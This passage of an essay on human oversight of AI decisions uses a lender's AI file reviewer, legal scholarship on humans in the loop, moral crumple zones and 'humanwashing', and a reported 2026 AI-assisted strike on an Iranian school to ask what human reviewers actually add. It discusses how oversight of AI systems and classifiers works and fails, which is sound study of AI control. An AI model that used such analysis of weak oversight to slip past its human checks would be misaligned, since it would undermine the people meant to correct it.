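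The employees would have missed those two as well, so having them reread the files afterwards corrects nothing. It could even do harm if they can overrule the AI reviewer. Wrongly dismissing 5% of its 38 justified objections would let about two more errors through, doubling the daily total to four.

Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person lowered performance where AI had outperformed people, but the combination did better where it hadn't. On one task from the review, spotting fake hotel reviews, AI did substantially better without a human in the loop, according to a column in KMWorld. The legal scholar Orly Lobel has proposed barring people from some loops where they would add error and bias.

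The imagined AI reviewer is better than any that Anthropic, Apollo or AISI have tested. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers rejected six out of 1,053 that the classifier had allowed. But that is so few that it is worth asking what the lender's employees are for besides catching errors.

### Nine roles for a person

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that lawmakers may want a person to fill. At the lender, they might look like this:

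| Role | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catches the misread salary |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it breaks down |
| Justificatory | Gives the applicant reasons for a refusal |
| Dignitary | Spares the applicant a decision made only by a machine |
| Accountability | Bears responsibility for the decision |
| Stand-in | Shows that the lender has done something about the risks |
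| Friction | Slows the process down |
| Warm body | Keeps a job |
| Interface | Helps the applicant deal with the system |

The thought experiment removes only the human's corrective role, and only while the AI reviewer stays that good. The lender would therefore still need people who check samples of the AI reviewer's work and can switch it off.

Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers rarely specify which role the human should play, although the role determines what that person needs. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains decisions needs insight into the system but not the power to overrule it, and someone who is there only to take the blame needs neither. They read the draft AI Act's oversight requirement as aiming both to correct errors and to protect the dignity of the people affected. Two corporate advisers, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin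 Kim, similarly argue for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that an organisation should decide what oversight is for before it chooses the overseer.

Some of these roles are weak reasons to involve a person in every file. If the lender wants friction, it can program a day's delay. Protecting jobs is a more serious aim. Just Tech (2026) describes human-in-the-loop laws as a vital protection for workers and cites a new Washington state law that requires physicians to review certain algorithmic decisions. But keeping a job for the worker's sake can harm the people affected by the decisions. Crootof and colleagues doubt the value of protecting doctors' jobs if the protected doctors injure more patients.

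### Someone to answer for the decision

Even the imagined AI reviewer misses two errors a day, and an applicant the lender wrongly refuses will want to know who is responsible. An employee who signs each file seems the obvious person to ask.

But the AI reviewer catches everything the employee would catch, so the employee would have missed any error that remains. According to Crootof and colleagues, a person can legitimately bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. An employee who has all four and knows that the AI reviewer is more reliable should usually defer to it, and it would be strange to blame them for doing so.

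The people who chose the AI reviewer, tested it and can withdraw it have more responsibility. That fits answerability in anticipatory oversight, where the head of credit must explain limits set in advance. Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes a similar change to the law, moving liability from the people in the loop to those outside it. For example, IDx-DR, a system that diagnoses an eye disease without a doctor's involvement, is already covered by its own malpractice insurance.

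The drawback is that people higher up can more easily pass responsibility to one another. The supplier can point to the lender's settings, the head of credit to the supplier's test results, and the board to both. A signature on each file at least identifies someone who is responsible. The lender could get the same benefit by making one person responsible for the whole system, provided that person can stop it. Accountability is therefore a reason to put a human in charge of the system, but not to require one in each case.

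### A chance to be heard

Applicants often know things that aren't in their file. A low income may reflect a year of parental leave, or a debt may belong to somebody with the same name. Crootof and colleagues argue that a legal system is legitimate partly because it lets people tell their own story, which they can do only if they know what the other side is saying about them.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud and sent automated questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't check. If they didn't respond, MIDAS began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. When a human reviewed the allegations, 44% were still wrong. The state then agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination, which was an improvement on MIDAS alone but did not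 ensure that the accused had received the questions.

A right to be heard doesn't require a person to review every file. Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, suggest putting humans in the loop only on appeal. If applicants appealed 5% of the lender's 600 daily refusals and each appeal took half an hour, two employees could hear all 30, compared with the seven needed to read every refusal.

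Appeals won't catch every error, because some applicants won't know that the lender made a mistake, and nobody appeals against a loan they should not have received. The officer who hears appeals may also become complacent. If one of the AI reviewer's two missed errors is a wrong refusal, at most one appeal in 30 corrects such an error, so an officer who rejected every appeal would nearly always be right. The officer should therefore concentrate on what the applicant has added to the file.

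An AI system might well handle appeals over purely factual disputes, such as a missing bank statement, better than a person would. A human officer is more useful when the applicant accepts the facts but objects to the lender's criteria, because someone with authority then has to decide whether to depart from those criteria. EU law also gives applicants a right to human intervention after many automated decisions, however good the AI is.

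### A decision by a person

Some people think that a machine should not make important decisions about a person at all, whatever its error rate. On this view, even a correct automated refusal can be disrespectful, because it treats the applicant as an object, or as what the legal scholar Lee Bygrave calls a "data shadow".

Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of this argument. In the strong form, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human, while in the weak form, respect comes from what the human does, such as considering unusual circumstances or listening to an objection. The weak form adds nothing to the case for appeals and exceptions, and only the strong form requires a person to decide every applicant's case.

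An employee's 14-second review does not seem to honour an applicant's dignity. A careful human decision might, but requiring one for every applicant would lead to more wrong refusals. If half of the missed errors are wrong refusals, employees who miss ten errors a day wrongly refuse loans to five people, four more than the AI reviewer does. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whose argument Green (2022) discusses in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, suggests that people might be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

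Public opinion doesn't settle the matter either. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But their views depended far more on whether the data had been collected for that particular decision or aggregated by a third party. A lender that wanted applicants to feel respected might do better to change where it gets its data.

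The strong argument is more persuasive for a prison sentence or an order to kill than for a car loan. For loans, a reasonable compromise would be to tell applicants the error rates of both the human and the AI and let them choose which one decides. The lender would then have to keep enough skilled staff to offer a real choice, and not make applicants who choose a human wait three months.

### Exceptions to the rules

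The thought experiment defines an error by the lender's own criteria, so it leaves out cases where applying those criteria correctly gives a bad result. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that calculates the risk of a treatment, which may be built on the reasonable assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption fails for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them, but a doctor who knows the patient can adjust the advice.

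If the AI reviewer also recognised every exception the staff would, that would answer the point for transfusions, where the exception follows from a fact about the patient, but not for a loan applicant who earned little for a year while caring for a dying parent. Whether to overlook that year is a choice about what kind of lender to be, and an AI reviewer that predicts the staff's choice still relies on people having made it.

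Too many exceptions would also defeat the purpose of having criteria. Two people with the same income and debts could get different answers depending on who read their files, and the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment used their freedom partly to favour applicants they already preferred. So this reason supports sending only unusual cases to a person, who records the reason for any exception. The head of credit can then decide whether the exception should become part of the rule.

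### Power over the criteria

Suppose ten lenders buy the same screening system and AI reviewer from one supplier. If one lender wrongly refuses an applicant, the other nine probably will too, so applying elsewhere is unlikely to help. A software update could change who gets credit across a whole region. Over time, the supplier might come to set the lending criteria, even if the AI reviewer applied them perfectly.

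Accuracy does not resolve this worry, and a human signature doesn't either, because employees who confirm whatever the supplier's system recommends hold no power that the supplier lacks. A lender keeps control by writing its own criteria, keeping its own test cases and being able to change supplier. It can change supplier only if some of its staff can still decide applications unaided, which is a reason to have people decide a small share of files from scratch, even if they do it slightly worse. Frank Pasquale, whose work Crootof and colleagues discuss, likewise argues that people need to keep meaningful professional work partly for the sake of community governance.

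The objection is that loan officers' power was never harmless, and that a lender can protect itself against a supplier with contracts and competition. Those protections may be enough for one lender, but the argument is weaker if all ten lenders have dismissed the people who knew how to assess a loan, because then none of them can credibly threaten to leave the supplier.

### The human as a shield

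Most of these reasons support having people handle appeals, deal with exceptions, or take charge of the system. Organisations often put people at the end of each decision instead, and critics suspect they do this because having a person there protects the organisation.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it. Unlike the car part, which protects the driver, it protects the system at the expense of its nearest operator. Elish says this can happen by accident as well as by design.

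One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A filter that had given trouble for weeks became clogged, and two workers who tried to clear it accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so its operators inferred from another reading that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

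Within two weeks a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made it worse, as Elish accepts. But an investigator who looked only at the last human action would have missed that managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down to repair the filter, and that designers had built a control room that misled the people in it.

Crootof and colleagues argue that as long as the law places liability on whoever was involved at the moment of the decision, designers have an incentive to put a person there even if that person can't affect the outcome. After the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors, the US Navy charged the destroyer's captain with homicide. The notice showing which station controlled the steering was so small that neither helmsman realised it was the wrong station. The Navy then committed nearly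 half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers.

An employee who signs off after a nearly perfect AI reviewer would be especially convenient to blame. If they approve one of the two errors the AI missed, their signature is on it. If they overrule the AI and turn out to be wrong, they look even worse. McClune (2026) observes in *AI's human in the loop means you* that the AI Act requires a person who can override the AI system, while the systems around that person penalise them for doing it.

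A human can also protect an organisation before anything goes wrong, by making its system look safe. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing". They test for it by asking what effect the human is supposed to have on the decision, and what evidence there is for that effect. In the thought experiment, the lender would be humanwashing if it advertised that a loan officer checks every application, because the officer's checks correct nothing. It could honestly advertise that a loan officer with power to reverse the decision hears every appeal, if that were true.

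### Green's critique and proposal

Lawmakers may be helping organisations to do this. Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, and found that they depend on people being able to oversee the algorithms, when the evidence suggests people can't. The requirement then does harm, because it lets an agency defend a flawed algorithm that it could not otherwise have defended. When the algorithm fails, front-line staff get the blame.

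In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a tool that assesses an offender's risk of committing another crime, partly because judges remained free to disregard it. The court also required a warning about the tool's limitations. Crootof and colleagues cite a later experiment in which such warnings had limited effects.

Green would replace this with institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, based on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It would also need evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the system only if the justification was approved.

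If the lender had to do this, pointing to two employees and a "confirm" button would no longer be enough. It would have to run a trial with seeded errors, which the employees would probably fail at 14 seconds per file. In the thought experiment, even careful reviewers would add nothing to the AI reviewer's work. The lender would then have to give its real reason for wanting a person involved in each case, or move that person to appeals. That seems to be the proposal's main advantage, though it is hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires a human overseer.

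One objection is that delay also harms people. If the lender's unaided staff got 100 decisions a day wrong and the new arrangement would get two wrong, six months of trials and hearings would mean more than 12,000 additional wrong decisions. Another objection is that the old process never had to meet this requirement. An agency could respond with a limited trial on real cases, but it would then be using the system on some people before the public had approved it.

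Evidence from before launch also goes out of date. Reviewers who do well in a three-week trial may be complacent a year later, so the agency would need to repeat the test. Public approval suits a government agency better than a private lender, which has no voters, though a financial regulator could stand in for them. A majority might also approve a system that treats a minority badly.

### The school in Minab

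The hardest test of these ideas so far is a US missile strike that hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that 123 schoolchildren were killed. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

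American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that analyses data from satellites, drones and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. With its help, they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. The site had changed, but the military's record of it had not been adequately updated, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). In an unreleased review, the Pentagon reportedly blames outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system.

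Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude played in the strike. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in this case.

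No official findings have appeared to confirm or correct any of this. The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the findings had been nearly finished for months and that the Pentagon would withhold them until at least 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

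### What "a human makes the final decision" settles

If Petraeus is right, somebody had to approve the strike, so Maven did not launch it by itself. That matters to anyone who thinks that only a person should decide to kill. But the person who approved it may not have known what was on the site. If the record on the screen still described a military target, the officer was like a loan officer who sees an income of 5,200 but not the payslip.

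It also doesn't establish how long the person had for each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 50 officers sharing them equally would have had more than an hour for each. The published figures don't include the number of people who approved targets. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

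Most importantly, the phrase picks out one person from many who may share responsibility. Somebody should have updated the record, and others cut the civilian-harm staff and decided how fast the targeting should go. The officer at the end of the process may have been careless, or may have done everything possible with a false record. Whether that officer deserves blame depends on what they knew, what they could have checked and what they were free to refuse. Either way, the commanders are still responsible for the earlier choices, and whether Palantir's software should have flagged an old record remains an open question.

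Green's proposal would have required evidence, before the war, that approvers could catch outdated records at the speed the military intended to work. A tester could have seeded the target list with sites that had since become schools or clinics. Public approval would be much harder because armed forces keep their targeting methods secret. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, objects that the United States has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause during a war could endanger soldiers and other civilians, so commanders would resist an automatic one. The audit and public account need not stop any operation, and they would cover the people who made the earlier choices as well as whoever gave final approval.
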